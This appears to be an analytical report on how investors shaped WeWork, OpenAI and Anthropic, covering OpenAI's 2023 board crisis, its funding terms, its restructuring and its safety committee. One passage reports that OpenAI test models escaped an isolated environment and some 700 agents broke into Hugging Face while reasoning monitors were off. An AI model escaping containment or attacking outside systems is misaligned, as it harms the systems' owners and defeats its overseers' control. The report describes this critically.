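SoftBank may have weakened the controls at companies like WeWork, chosen companies whose controls were already weak, or failed to fix the problems it found. More than one of these explanations could be true, and there is some evidence for each at WeWork.

SoftBank's choice of companies explains part of what happened. Neumann already had his special voting shares when SoftBank invested, and WeWork was already losing money. Son said he chose founders by instinct, citing things like the sparkle in their eyes. An investor who picks founders for their boldness will end up with bold founders even if he never advises them. The fund also tended to buy into startups that leading venture firms had already backed, so many of the startups' habits and board arrangements predated SoftBank's investment.

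But selection cannot explain why WeWork became more aggressive afterwards. Former officials of SoftBank and WeWork told Lee that Son may have been unwilling to listen even to Neumann's own doubts. If so, WeWork is an unusually direct example of an investor wanting more risk than the founder did, as the theory of risk-seeking venture funds predicts. Son's admission is also good evidence, since he had no obvious reason to exaggerate his responsibility.

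However, this evidence concerns growth, and nobody in these accounts describes Son telling Neumann to tolerate conflicts of interest or weaken WeWork's accounting. Fast growth can strain a company's controls without such instructions, but it is hard to know how much of WeWork's trouble came from that strain.

Zume, a startup that used robots to make pizza, is a small example of a control weakening after SoftBank invested. SoftBank put in $375 million, and the chief executive expanded the company's mission from pizza to rethinking American food production. At a staff meeting in the summer of 2019, someone anonymously asked whether Zume was the next Theranos. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that Zume then banned anonymous questions at these meetings, although a spokesman said employees had another way to submit them. There is no sign that SoftBank asked for the ban. Anonymous questions give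 staff an easy way to raise problems, and AI developers rely on similar channels.

The evidence that SoftBank failed to correct problems is much stronger. Its vice chairman, Ron Fisher, sat on WeWork's board when the company filed to go public. SoftBank had been an owner for two years by then, but outside investors rejected WeWork within weeks of reading its listing papers. Son had received warnings from his advisers and some of his own directors, and he overruled them. Edmans and Holderness's reasoning implies that an investor with more than $10 billion at stake should have been willing to pay for almost any investigation, but monitoring is little use if the person in charge has already made up his mind.

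SoftBank could intervene when it wanted to. In 2019, it replaced the chief executive of the car-leasing startup Fair with one of its own people, but only after Fair had burned through almost $400 million in ten months. Erickson says this was supposedly the first time SoftBank had done so.

Coupang and DoorDash took money from the Vision Fund and did well, so SoftBank's pressure was not enough by itself to ruin a company. Perhaps they had better businesses, or managers who spent the money more sensibly. But a high share price is weak evidence of good controls, since a company can grow for years before anyone discovers what it neglected.

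No study appears to compare the internal controls of Vision Fund companies with those of similar startups funded by other investors. *Softbank Vision Fund* (Beyer, Siegel and Bekele, 2022), a Stanford teaching case, follows one of the fund's managing partners through due diligence and the support she gives companies afterwards. The case can show how the fund worked, but not how its companies would have developed without it.

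Even a careful comparison of startups with and without SoftBank funding could miss much of SoftBank's influence. Lee reports that Sequoia and Tiger Global came under pressure to match the size of the Vision Fund's investments, so startups that took their money instead may also have grown faster as a result. If controls weakened in both groups, researchers would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that SoftBank had no effect.

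## Case history: the dismissal and return of OpenAI's chief executive

Unlike SoftBank, which had one of its executives on WeWork's board, Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in November 2023. That month, the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without consulting Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. Microsoft and most of OpenAI's staff helped him return, so it is hard to tell how much of the result was due to Microsoft.

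### Who controlled OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and the board's duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI here means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Investors in the subsidiary could earn profits up to a cap, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit.

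The caps were generous, at up to 100 times the investment. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote in 2019 that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies", according to court exhibits described by the technology news site GeekWire. In a January 2023 memo, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion. GeekWire reports that a footnote described a 20% annual increase from 2025, which would bring the return to about $190 billion after four years.

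Under terms reported by Fortune (2023) that month, Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its investment, and would then have a 49% stake. OpenAI would have to make more than $17 billion in profit for Microsoft to recover $13 billion. OpenAI was on course for about $1 billion in revenue that year, so Microsoft needed it to grow far larger.

Microsoft had few control rights over OpenAI. According to *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, Microsoft could appoint a director under its 2019 and 2021 agreements but never did, and the 2023 agreement left out that right. Microsoft did have an effective veto over "Major Decisions", such as a merger or a change of structure, because it had supplied 85% of the limited partners' money in 2019. But the board was responsible for choosing the chief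 executive.

Microsoft's informal leverage was much greater. It was OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing capacity and had an exclusive licence to most of its technology, though not to AGI. Albergotti (2023) reported during the crisis that Microsoft had handed over only a fraction of its latest $10 billion investment, much of which was to come as computing rather than cash (*OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft’s $10 billion investment*).

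Microsoft's money had already affected OpenAI's priorities. In 2022, people inside OpenAI most often cited the goal of $100 million in revenue, according to notes written at the time by Mira Murati, then one of its vice presidents. GeekWire reports that Altman had told employees that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott, wanted OpenAI to reach this target to justify the next investment. OpenAI hired more people to sell its products. Although this account of what Microsoft said is second-hand, it is unusually direct evidence that an investor's money pushed a frontier AI developer to grow faster.

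### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They said in a public statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice. Brockman resigned that night, as did the head of research and a handful of other researchers.

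By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and the shares they had yet to receive. Late on Sunday, he announced that Altman would lead a new research lab at Microsoft. On Monday, a large majority of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to move there unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. On Tuesday morning, Scott publicly promised a job to any of them who wanted one.

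Microsoft's licence and computers made this offer more credible than one from most other employers, which would have had to start again with new models and find the chips to train them. Even if Microsoft had lost OpenAI as a partner, it could probably have kept much of what it had paid for.

OpenAI, by contrast, could hardly work without Microsoft. Altman had once told an interviewer that losing Microsoft's servers would leave OpenAI's work "effectively paralyzed". There is no threat to cut off the servers in the CMA's decision, which is heavily redacted, or in the court exhibits that GeekWire describes. Microsoft's contract also obliged it to supply supercomputers. The CMA found that Microsoft had very little direct contact with the directors that week, but they could work out for themselves what would happen if Microsoft stopped cooperating.

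Employees also risked losing a chance to sell their shares to Thrive Capital, a venture firm. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reports that outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering marking OpenAI's shares down to zero. The sale to Thrive closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, about 2.8 times the previous year's $29 billion. Employees who wanted to sell therefore had a strong financial reason to want Altman back, whatever they thought of his honesty.

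On Tuesday night, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. D'Angelo stayed on the board, joined by the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers.

### Why the directors dismissed him

A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, they attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the previous directors, not to concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. They also found that the directors had the power to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The deal that brought Altman back also created the new board, so the committee had a reason to welcome that conclusion.

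Toner told an interviewer that Altman had lied to other directors to push her off the board (Fortune, 2024). She said he was angry about a paper she had co-written that described Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. She and McCauley had also learned of ChatGPT's launch from posts on Twitter.

Other senior people had similar complaints. Murati, technology chief by 2023, testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Sutskever testified that he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal.

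WilmerHale's finding and Toner's account can both be true. A director can believe that no current product is dangerous and still conclude that she cannot oversee a chief executive who misleads her. If she learns about a launch from Twitter, she cannot ask beforehand whether it is safe. So the dismissal did concern the board's ability to stop a dangerous model, though it probably wasn't a dispute about one.

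### Evidence from the Musk trial

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competing developer, sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft for what he called a betrayal of the nonprofit's mission. On 18 May 2026, a jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed. The jury therefore did not decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its duties, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk said he would appeal. The exhibits are still useful, although his lawyers chose many of them to support his case.

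In text messages on Tuesday 21 November, Altman asked Microsoft's executives about possible directors. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, and testified that he did so because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. GeekWire reports that when Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella suggested had a background in safety, Nadella said he didn't think safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to make sure that OpenAI "doesn't blow up".

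It is less clear how much these opinions mattered. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his advice. Summers got a seat even though Smith had called him "too risky". Greene and Gordon did not get seats, and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, joined the board in March 2024. The CMA concluded that Altman had consulted Microsoft but that Microsoft's role in choosing the board "was not decisive". Still, Microsoft helped screen candidates despite being an investor with no formal say over the board, and its known objections were about competition.

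Musk also alleged that Microsoft had helped engineer the 2023 "coup" and seize the board, according to California Insider. The short notice Microsoft received is evidence that it did not plan the dismissal. Nadella said he had not wanted to hire OpenAI's staff either, but that it would have been worse if they had "go[ne] to our competition". Reports of the trial include little about what Thrive and the other investors did that week.

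### Investors, employees or the board's silence

The staff revolt began before Microsoft made its public offer. Several researchers resigned on Friday night, and Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of others had promised Altman and Brockman they would resign too. If most employees had supported the directors, Microsoft would have gained Altman and a few colleagues, and the board would have kept a working company that was short of money.

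But most of the staff signed the letter only after Nadella's announcement, and it said they would go to Microsoft. Without Microsoft's offer, hundreds of people would have had to look for jobs separately, and some might have decided to wait. The CMA concluded that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support, but described Microsoft as "an influential actor, rather than a driver". That seems about right, because most of the pressure came from the employees, though Microsoft made it much safer for them to act.

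The directors' conduct also helped their opponents. WilmerHale found that they had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or advance notice to important stakeholders, and had not expected to destabilise the company. Nadella testified that he never received a specific explanation beyond the public statement, and he called the board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city". If the directors had published on Friday what Toner said six months later, some employees might have hesitated to sign the letter. Murati's testimony suggests that at least one senior executive could have supported parts of their account.

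An explanation would have helped most with employees who cared more about the mission than the money, but it would not have saved the share sale or given OpenAI another supplier of computing capacity. Nobody knows how many such employees there were, so it is hard to say what would have happened if the directors had dismissed Altman for trying to release a dangerous model. The financial pressure would have been the same, but more employees might have taken the board's side.

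### The "amoral drift" argument

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use "amoral drift" to describe how market pressure leads companies to give up their social aims. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 because it refuses to pollute, and a bidder who would pollute offers $110. A shareholder who owns one of a million shares may hate pollution, but her decision will almost certainly not affect the outcome, so she takes the extra $10. If most shareholders think this way, the bid succeeds. Directors who want to keep control therefore start polluting before any bidder appears.

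OpenAI's investors could not vote out the board or sell control to a bidder. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the pressure came from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who share in the profits and provide something the company cannot do without. Suppliers and employees paid only in cash generally want a stable company, much as lenders do, but owning shares gives them a reason to take risks. Superstakeholders can also threaten to leave. By this account, OpenAI and Anthropic both weakened ordinary shareholders, who were never the main threat, but left superstakeholders unchecked.

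No direct reply seems to have been published, but a good one could draw on the findings of WilmerHale and the CMA. If the directors were not objecting to an unsafe product or the pace of development, their defeat does not show that profit won out over safety. Employees might also have signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman or because an unexplained dismissal looked unfair. The chapter acknowledges that it "can only speculate" about what happened. OpenAI also went on to act against Microsoft's interests by finding other investors and other sources of computing, which a company captured by Microsoft would not be expected to do.

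This reply weakens the chapter's account of November 2023 more than it weakens the chapter's general argument. Independence from Microsoft does not imply loyalty to the mission, since OpenAI's new investors also wanted a return. Whatever the employees' motives, the board could not make the dismissal last a week, even though it had a clear legal right to dismiss the chief executive. A future board acting on safety grounds would face the same difficulty if its staff and main supplier opposed it.

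### Microsoft's observer seat

During the dispute, Nadella said that "surprises are bad" and called for changes in OpenAI's governance (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). In December 2023, Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to the nonprofit's board meetings. An observer could not have blocked Altman's dismissal but would probably have given Microsoft more than an hour's warning.

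The CMA opened its investigation on 8 December, partly because of Microsoft's role in Altman's return. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, after about seven months. Apple would not observe the board either, according to *It's for the best that Microsoft and Apple won't be observing OpenAI's board meetings* (Meyer, 2024).

Losing the seat seems to have made little difference to Microsoft's influence. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft could not materially influence it, but in September 2024, two months after Microsoft lost the seat, OpenAI described Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft used its leverage. The CMA decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. The CMA was applying competition law and did not examine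 whether that influence affected safety.

Microsoft lost some of its leverage as OpenAI found alternatives. Nadella became less willing to invest billions more after the dismissal, according to a New York Times report summarised by The Decoder. In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive, SoftBank, Nvidia and Microsoft. In January 2025, Microsoft replaced its exclusive right to supply most new computing capacity with a right of first refusal. Microsoft could still veto changes to OpenAI's structure, so OpenAI needed it to waive that veto for the restructuring later that year.

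## Contracts: the funding terms that reshaped OpenAI

Microsoft could veto a restructuring of OpenAI, but from October 2024, OpenAI stood to lose billions of dollars under its contracts with other investors if it kept its old structure. It restructured within thirteen months. Some of the contract terms are public because SoftBank and Amazon disclosed them to their shareholders, which makes this the best-documented case of investors' money changing how a frontier AI developer is organised.

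### The 2024 round

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion. Investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not complete its move to a for-profit structure within two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024). The Peak, citing the New York Times, reported instead that the money would turn into debt. ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain*, citing Reuters, reported that some investors could renegotiate or take back their funds. On any of these accounts, OpenAI might have owed its investors up to $6.6 billion if it missed the October 2026 deadline. It would probably have spent the money by then, since The Peak put OpenAI's 2024 spending on training models at about $7 billion.

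This threat mattered more if OpenAI was doing badly. By March 2025, SoftBank was willing to invest at a valuation of $260 billion, so a stake bought for $100 million in the 2024 round was worth about $166 million on paper. Few investors would swap that for a $100 million refund. If the valuation had instead fallen to $80 billion, the stake would have been worth about $51 million, and nearly all investors would have wanted refunds when OpenAI could least afford them.

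Thrive Capital also had an option to invest another $1 billion the next year, at the 2024 valuation, if OpenAI reached an undisclosed revenue goal. This is the only known condition in the round tied directly to growth. It was a weak incentive, because a fast-growing company could have sold the same shares to another investor for more.

In a December 2024 blog post quoted by Fortune (2024), OpenAI said it wanted to restructure because investors providing this much capital needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". So OpenAI's managers wanted the change too, and they may have accepted a deadline they already meant to meet.

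### SoftBank's $20 billion clause

SoftBank's terms were much harder to ignore. In March 2025, it agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, including up to $10 billion from co-investors, according to its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI would get $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion in December. The December payment would shrink to $10 billion if OpenAI had not completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year, or by early 2026 in certain circumstances. The waterfall set the order in which OpenAI's profits would go to its different owners, and included the caps on what investors could earn.

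Missing the deadline would have cost OpenAI $20 billion, three times what it had raised in the 2024 round. The clause also moved the effective deadline up from October 2026 to about the end of 2025. OpenAI could have slipped from October to November without losing any money, but a delay from December to the following spring would have cost it the full $20 billion.

If OpenAI had failed to restructure, it could have looked for the missing money elsewhere, but probably at a lower valuation. Raising $20 billion means selling about 7% of the company at a valuation of $260 billion, and about 13% at half that valuation.

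OpenAI finished restructuring on 28 October 2025. SoftBank paid everything it had promised, though it had once drastically cut a planned investment in WeWork. *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (SoftBank, 2025) put SoftBank's total stake in OpenAI at about 11% after the December payment.

A deadline like this weakens a company's position with anyone whose consent it needs. OpenAI needed Microsoft to waive its veto and the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. Each of them could have cost OpenAI $20 billion by holding out until the spring. The negotiations were private, but it seems likely that SoftBank's deadline helped the attorneys general get concessions on safety, an effect SoftBank presumably did not intend.

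SoftBank's published condition concerned profits and did not cover who appointed the directors. OpenAI had proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but it dropped that plan during 2025 after the attorneys general intervened, and SoftBank still paid in full. The investors' money therefore depended on ending the old profit limits, but apparently not on ending the nonprofit's control.

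### Amazon's $35 billion

Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest $15 billion in OpenAI at the end of March and another $35 billion later. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), it would have to pay the rest if OpenAI listed its shares in the United States or met "specified milestones". Amazon could also choose to pay at any time. Its obligation would lapse at the end of 2028.

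Amazon blacked out the milestone in the published contract. The Information reported in February that the milestone might be achieving AGI. According to GeekWire, Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was no longer signing deals "that stop when AGI gets reached", but that doesn't rule out a payment triggered by AGI.

The contract, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), fixes the number of shares at about 50.9 million, which works out at $688 each. Because the price was fixed, Amazon could pay $35 billion for $70 billion of stock if OpenAI's shares doubled in value. If they halved, Amazon could wait, and it would have to buy only if OpenAI listed or met the milestone. Like the refund right in the 2024 round, this condition would have hurt OpenAI most when it was already in trouble.

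If OpenAI had postponed a listing and borrowed the $35 billion at 8% a year in the meantime, each year of delay would have cost it $2.8 billion in interest. If it had reached the end of 2028 without a listing or the milestone, it could have lost the whole investment.

OpenAI did not have to wait. Amazon paid $13.7 billion between April and June and the last $21.3 billion in July, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not explain its decision. The first purchase looks voluntary, because a milestone would normally have obliged Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once. However, the contract also allowed partial purchases if the law permitted only some of the shares to change hands. With the full payment, Amazon owns about 6% of OpenAI, and Microsoft's stake is estimated at about 23%.

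| Agreement | What OpenAI had to do | Deadline | Money at stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 round | Complete its for-profit restructuring | October 2026 | Up to $6.6 billion to repay | OpenAI restructured a year early |
| SoftBank, March 2025 | Change how it divided its profits | End of 2025, or early 2026 in some cases | $20 billion | OpenAI restructured in October and SoftBank paid in full |
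| Amazon, February 2026 | List in the US or meet an undisclosed milestone | End of 2028 | Up to $35 billion, unless Amazon chose to pay anyway | Amazon paid by the end of July 2026, before any listing |

Alongside Amazon's investment, OpenAI expanded its existing $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon by $100 billion over eight years, twice what Amazon was investing. If the two companies' separate agreement to develop products together ended before Amazon had paid, Amazon would no longer have to invest. OpenAI therefore has to stay on good terms with Amazon as a supplier to receive its investment.

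### What changed in October 2025

OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation. Its nonprofit parent, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, and Microsoft received 27%. New investment has since diluted the Foundation's stake to a little over a fifth. Shareholders now hold ordinary equity, with no cap on their profits.

The end of the caps has already increased Microsoft's return on paper. In 2023, Microsoft's president projected a return of $92 billion on its investment. At OpenAI's spring 2026 valuation, Microsoft's stake was worth nearly $200 billion.

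A cap can also discourage gambling. In the earlier example, a cautious plan was worth $100 billion for certain, while a fast plan had a one-in-ten chance of $1.5 trillion. If a cap limited the owners to $500 billion, the fast plan would be worth only $50 billion to them on average, and they would choose the cautious plan. Any cap below $1 trillion would have the same effect. OpenAI's caps were so high that they may have restrained some investors very little. But they would have mattered most if AI became extremely profitable, the outcome for which someone might take the largest risks.

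Microsoft gave up some of its control over OpenAI in exchange for guaranteed revenue. It lost its right of first refusal over new computing capacity, and OpenAI became free to develop products jointly with other companies. In return, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, which it must pay for whether or not it releases a model on time.

The two companies changed their terms again in April 2026. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* explains that the licence is no longer exclusive and that OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud. New products still go to Microsoft's cloud first in most cases. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue until 2030, up to an undisclosed total, according to Quartz (2026). These payments no longer depend on whether OpenAI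 has reached AGI, so the two companies have one less financial reason to argue about how capable a model is.

### The agreement with the attorneys general

State attorneys general supervise charities. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes a review that lasted more than a year and included outside lawyers and financial advisers. California signed a separate agreement with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, the day before the restructuring, with conditions that largely overlap with Delaware's.

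Under the text published by the California Attorney General (2025), the foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them. It holds these powers through special Class N shares. (Anthropic's Class N shares, by contrast, carry no general vote.) The foundation must also approve any change to the company's mission, any sale of the company, and any new shares that carry a vote on directors. An investor therefore cannot buy a vote on directors unless the foundation agrees.

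On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the nonprofit's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally weigh the two against each other. If a safety test looked bad two weeks before a launch worth $5 billion, OpenAI's board could not count the $5 billion as a reason to go ahead, as the board of another public benefit corporation could.

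A Safety and Security Committee drawn from the foundation's board oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can order changes or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The company also had to sign a contract that effectively gives the committee the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings and see the same information as its directors.

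California's attorney general gets regular meetings with OpenAI and at least 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control or a weakening of its own rights. He can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review such a change. The notice does not give him a veto, so the foundation's board may still give up its Class N shares, and an attorney general who objected would have to go to court.

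### Did the nonprofit win back control?

Regulators have a good case that the settlement protected OpenAI's mission. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight, but the final one made that oversight enforceable. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist quoted in Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), agrees that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

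She has doubts about the people, because most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where, she says, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The same director may have to prepare a stock market listing and decide whether to delay a product that investors are waiting for. California requires annual training for directors with both roles, which seems a modest remedy.

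Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, calls it a major loss for the public in its *Update* (2026) but considers the mission-only rule on safety the most important concession. It notes that OpenAI has not published the committee's contract or explained which decisions count as "safety and security". If a decision to shorten testing counted as a scheduling matter rather than a safety one, the directors could consider revenue when making it.

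The coalition also found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff to help oversee the company. The committee consists of part-time directors, so it probably depends on the company for much of its information. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a grantmaking organisation. His description of the company is reasonable in that the safety researchers work there, but his description of the nonprofit is odd because it can halt a release.

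The agreement gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who would serve only on the foundation's board. OpenAI chose Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. He can attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

*OpenAI Report Card*, a website that critics published a year after the agreement, concludes that OpenAI has met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It counts eleven directors on the foundation's board, of whom only Christiano and Kolter are not also directors of the company. If a simple majority decides, those two could remove a company director only with the votes of four of the other nine, who would be voting on a colleague or on themselves.

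Directors can have their own financial interests in a company's business even if large investors are kept off the board. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares. Two directors appointed in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

The report card also criticises OpenAI for removing the word "safety" from its mission statement. But the agreement left the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation unchanged, and Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as compliant on this point. The report card's complaint that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in about two years is more serious, although a company can close a team and move its work elsewhere.

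### The committee's first year

The strongest evidence for OpenAI's side is that the committee has used its power. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody had resisted. OpenAI has not disclosed which models these were, how long the delays lasted or what they cost, so it is hard to know whether the committee has ever stopped a release the company badly wanted.

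That July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated computer environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents, models working on tasks by themselves, took part in the attack. Not For Private Gain, drawing on OpenAI's technical report, describes several missed chances to prevent the attack. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI patched before resuming testing three days later. OpenAI was not running its monitors of the models' written reasoning on these tests.

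Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier warnings. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation, and California's attorney general has opened his own. The coalition lists OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of this and other incidents. That legal judgement seems hasty, since engineers can make a bad mistake without weighing shareholders' profits. But the right to approve releases is little help if the danger arises during testing, before anyone asks for approval.

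OpenAI denies that it has put safety second. It publishes a safety framework and evaluations of its models. In August 2026 it promised new safeguards and slowed some of its training after a preliminary finding that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. So OpenAI accepted a short delay on safety grounds while it was preparing to list its shares, but only after a public embarrassment.

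### SoftBank's loans and the planned listing

SoftBank financed much of its stake with debt. It planned to borrow from Mizuho and other banks for its first payment in April 2025. In March 2026, it arranged a $40 billion bridge loan (SoftBank, *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2026). The loan was mainly for its next $30 billion investment in OpenAI, and SoftBank intended to repay it by raising longer-term financing. It drew $10 billion in April and another $10 billion in July.

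SoftBank's policy is to keep its net debt below 25% of the value of its holdings in normal times, and below 35% even in an emergency. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $110 billion at the spring valuation. If its holdings were worth $300 billion in total and its net debt were $60 billion, the ratio would be 20%. It would rise to about 24.5% if OpenAI lost half its value, and to nearly 28% if OpenAI lost three quarters, in which case SoftBank might have to sell assets or pay off debt.

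SoftBank therefore has a strong interest in a high valuation, and in a listing that would make its shares easier to sell. But it has no vote on OpenAI's directors, and it has paid its last instalment, so it has no more money to withhold under these contracts. Amazon gave up the same leverage when it paid early. Conditional funding gives investors leverage only until they pay, so a company faces this pressure again when it needs its next round.

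OpenAI could raise that money by going public, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. The restructuring made this easier, because buyers of listed shares expect a plain percentage of the company. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Musk's lawsuit sought to undo the conversion. The lawsuit failed, and he plans to appeal. Ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's business dealings before any listing.

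A stock market listing would not necessarily weaken the foundation's control, since its special shares would still elect the board. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm this and that the safety committee's contract would remain in force. Public shareholders could still put pressure on the company through its share price, especially if halting a release made the price fall.

### Safety terms and release decisions

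The published funding conditions concern restructuring, revenue, a stock market listing and an undisclosed milestone. None of them rewards OpenAI for testing a model or penalises it for releasing a dangerous one. The terms that mention safety came from the attorneys general.

There may be exceptions among the terms that remain secret. Amazon's contract let it refuse to pay after a "Specified Event", which OpenAI had to report within two business days of its senior managers learning of it. Amazon blacked out the definition, so the event could be a serious accident, a regulatory problem or something purely commercial. Amazon could also have refused to pay if OpenAI's assurances about its business had become untrue in a way that seriously damaged the business. A big enough accident might have had that effect, which would have given OpenAI a reason both to prevent accidents and to play them down.

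No public evidence shows an investor pressing OpenAI to release a particular model or cut its tests short. The $100 million revenue goal of 2022 is evidence of pressure to grow, but nobody has linked it to a specific release.

In the closest known case, the investor itself released the model. In 2022, Microsoft tried out an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in the Musk trial that the model did not present a huge risk but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

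The 2025 agreement may not fully close that gap, because it gives the Safety and Security Committee oversight of OpenAI and the affiliates OpenAI controls, but not of Microsoft. The committee could presumably stop OpenAI from giving Microsoft a model the committee considered dangerous. Whether it could stop Microsoft from releasing a model Microsoft already had would depend on the licence, which runs for another six years.

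## Charters: how Anthropic limits its investors' votes

OpenAI's safety terms came from two attorneys general, after its investors had pushed for a new structure. Anthropic wrote limits on investors into its charter and kept them when it went public in November 2026. The listing raised $81.3 billion, breaking the record SpaceX set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Zinner puts the total at nearly $120 billion, including a private sale to suppliers and the extra shares that the underwriting banks could buy. The buyers got almost no say in how Anthropic would spend the money.

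### Five classes of share

Anthropic set out five classes of stock in its October 2026 prospectus, and the final version kept them.

| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mostly strategic investors, such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires one |
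| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

The general vote covers most of what shareholders decide, including the election of the other three directors. The founders' single Class F share always counts for 50.1% of that vote, however many new shares Anthropic issues. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, which gives the seven founders roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the seven with about 2% of Anthropic but still more than half of the general vote.

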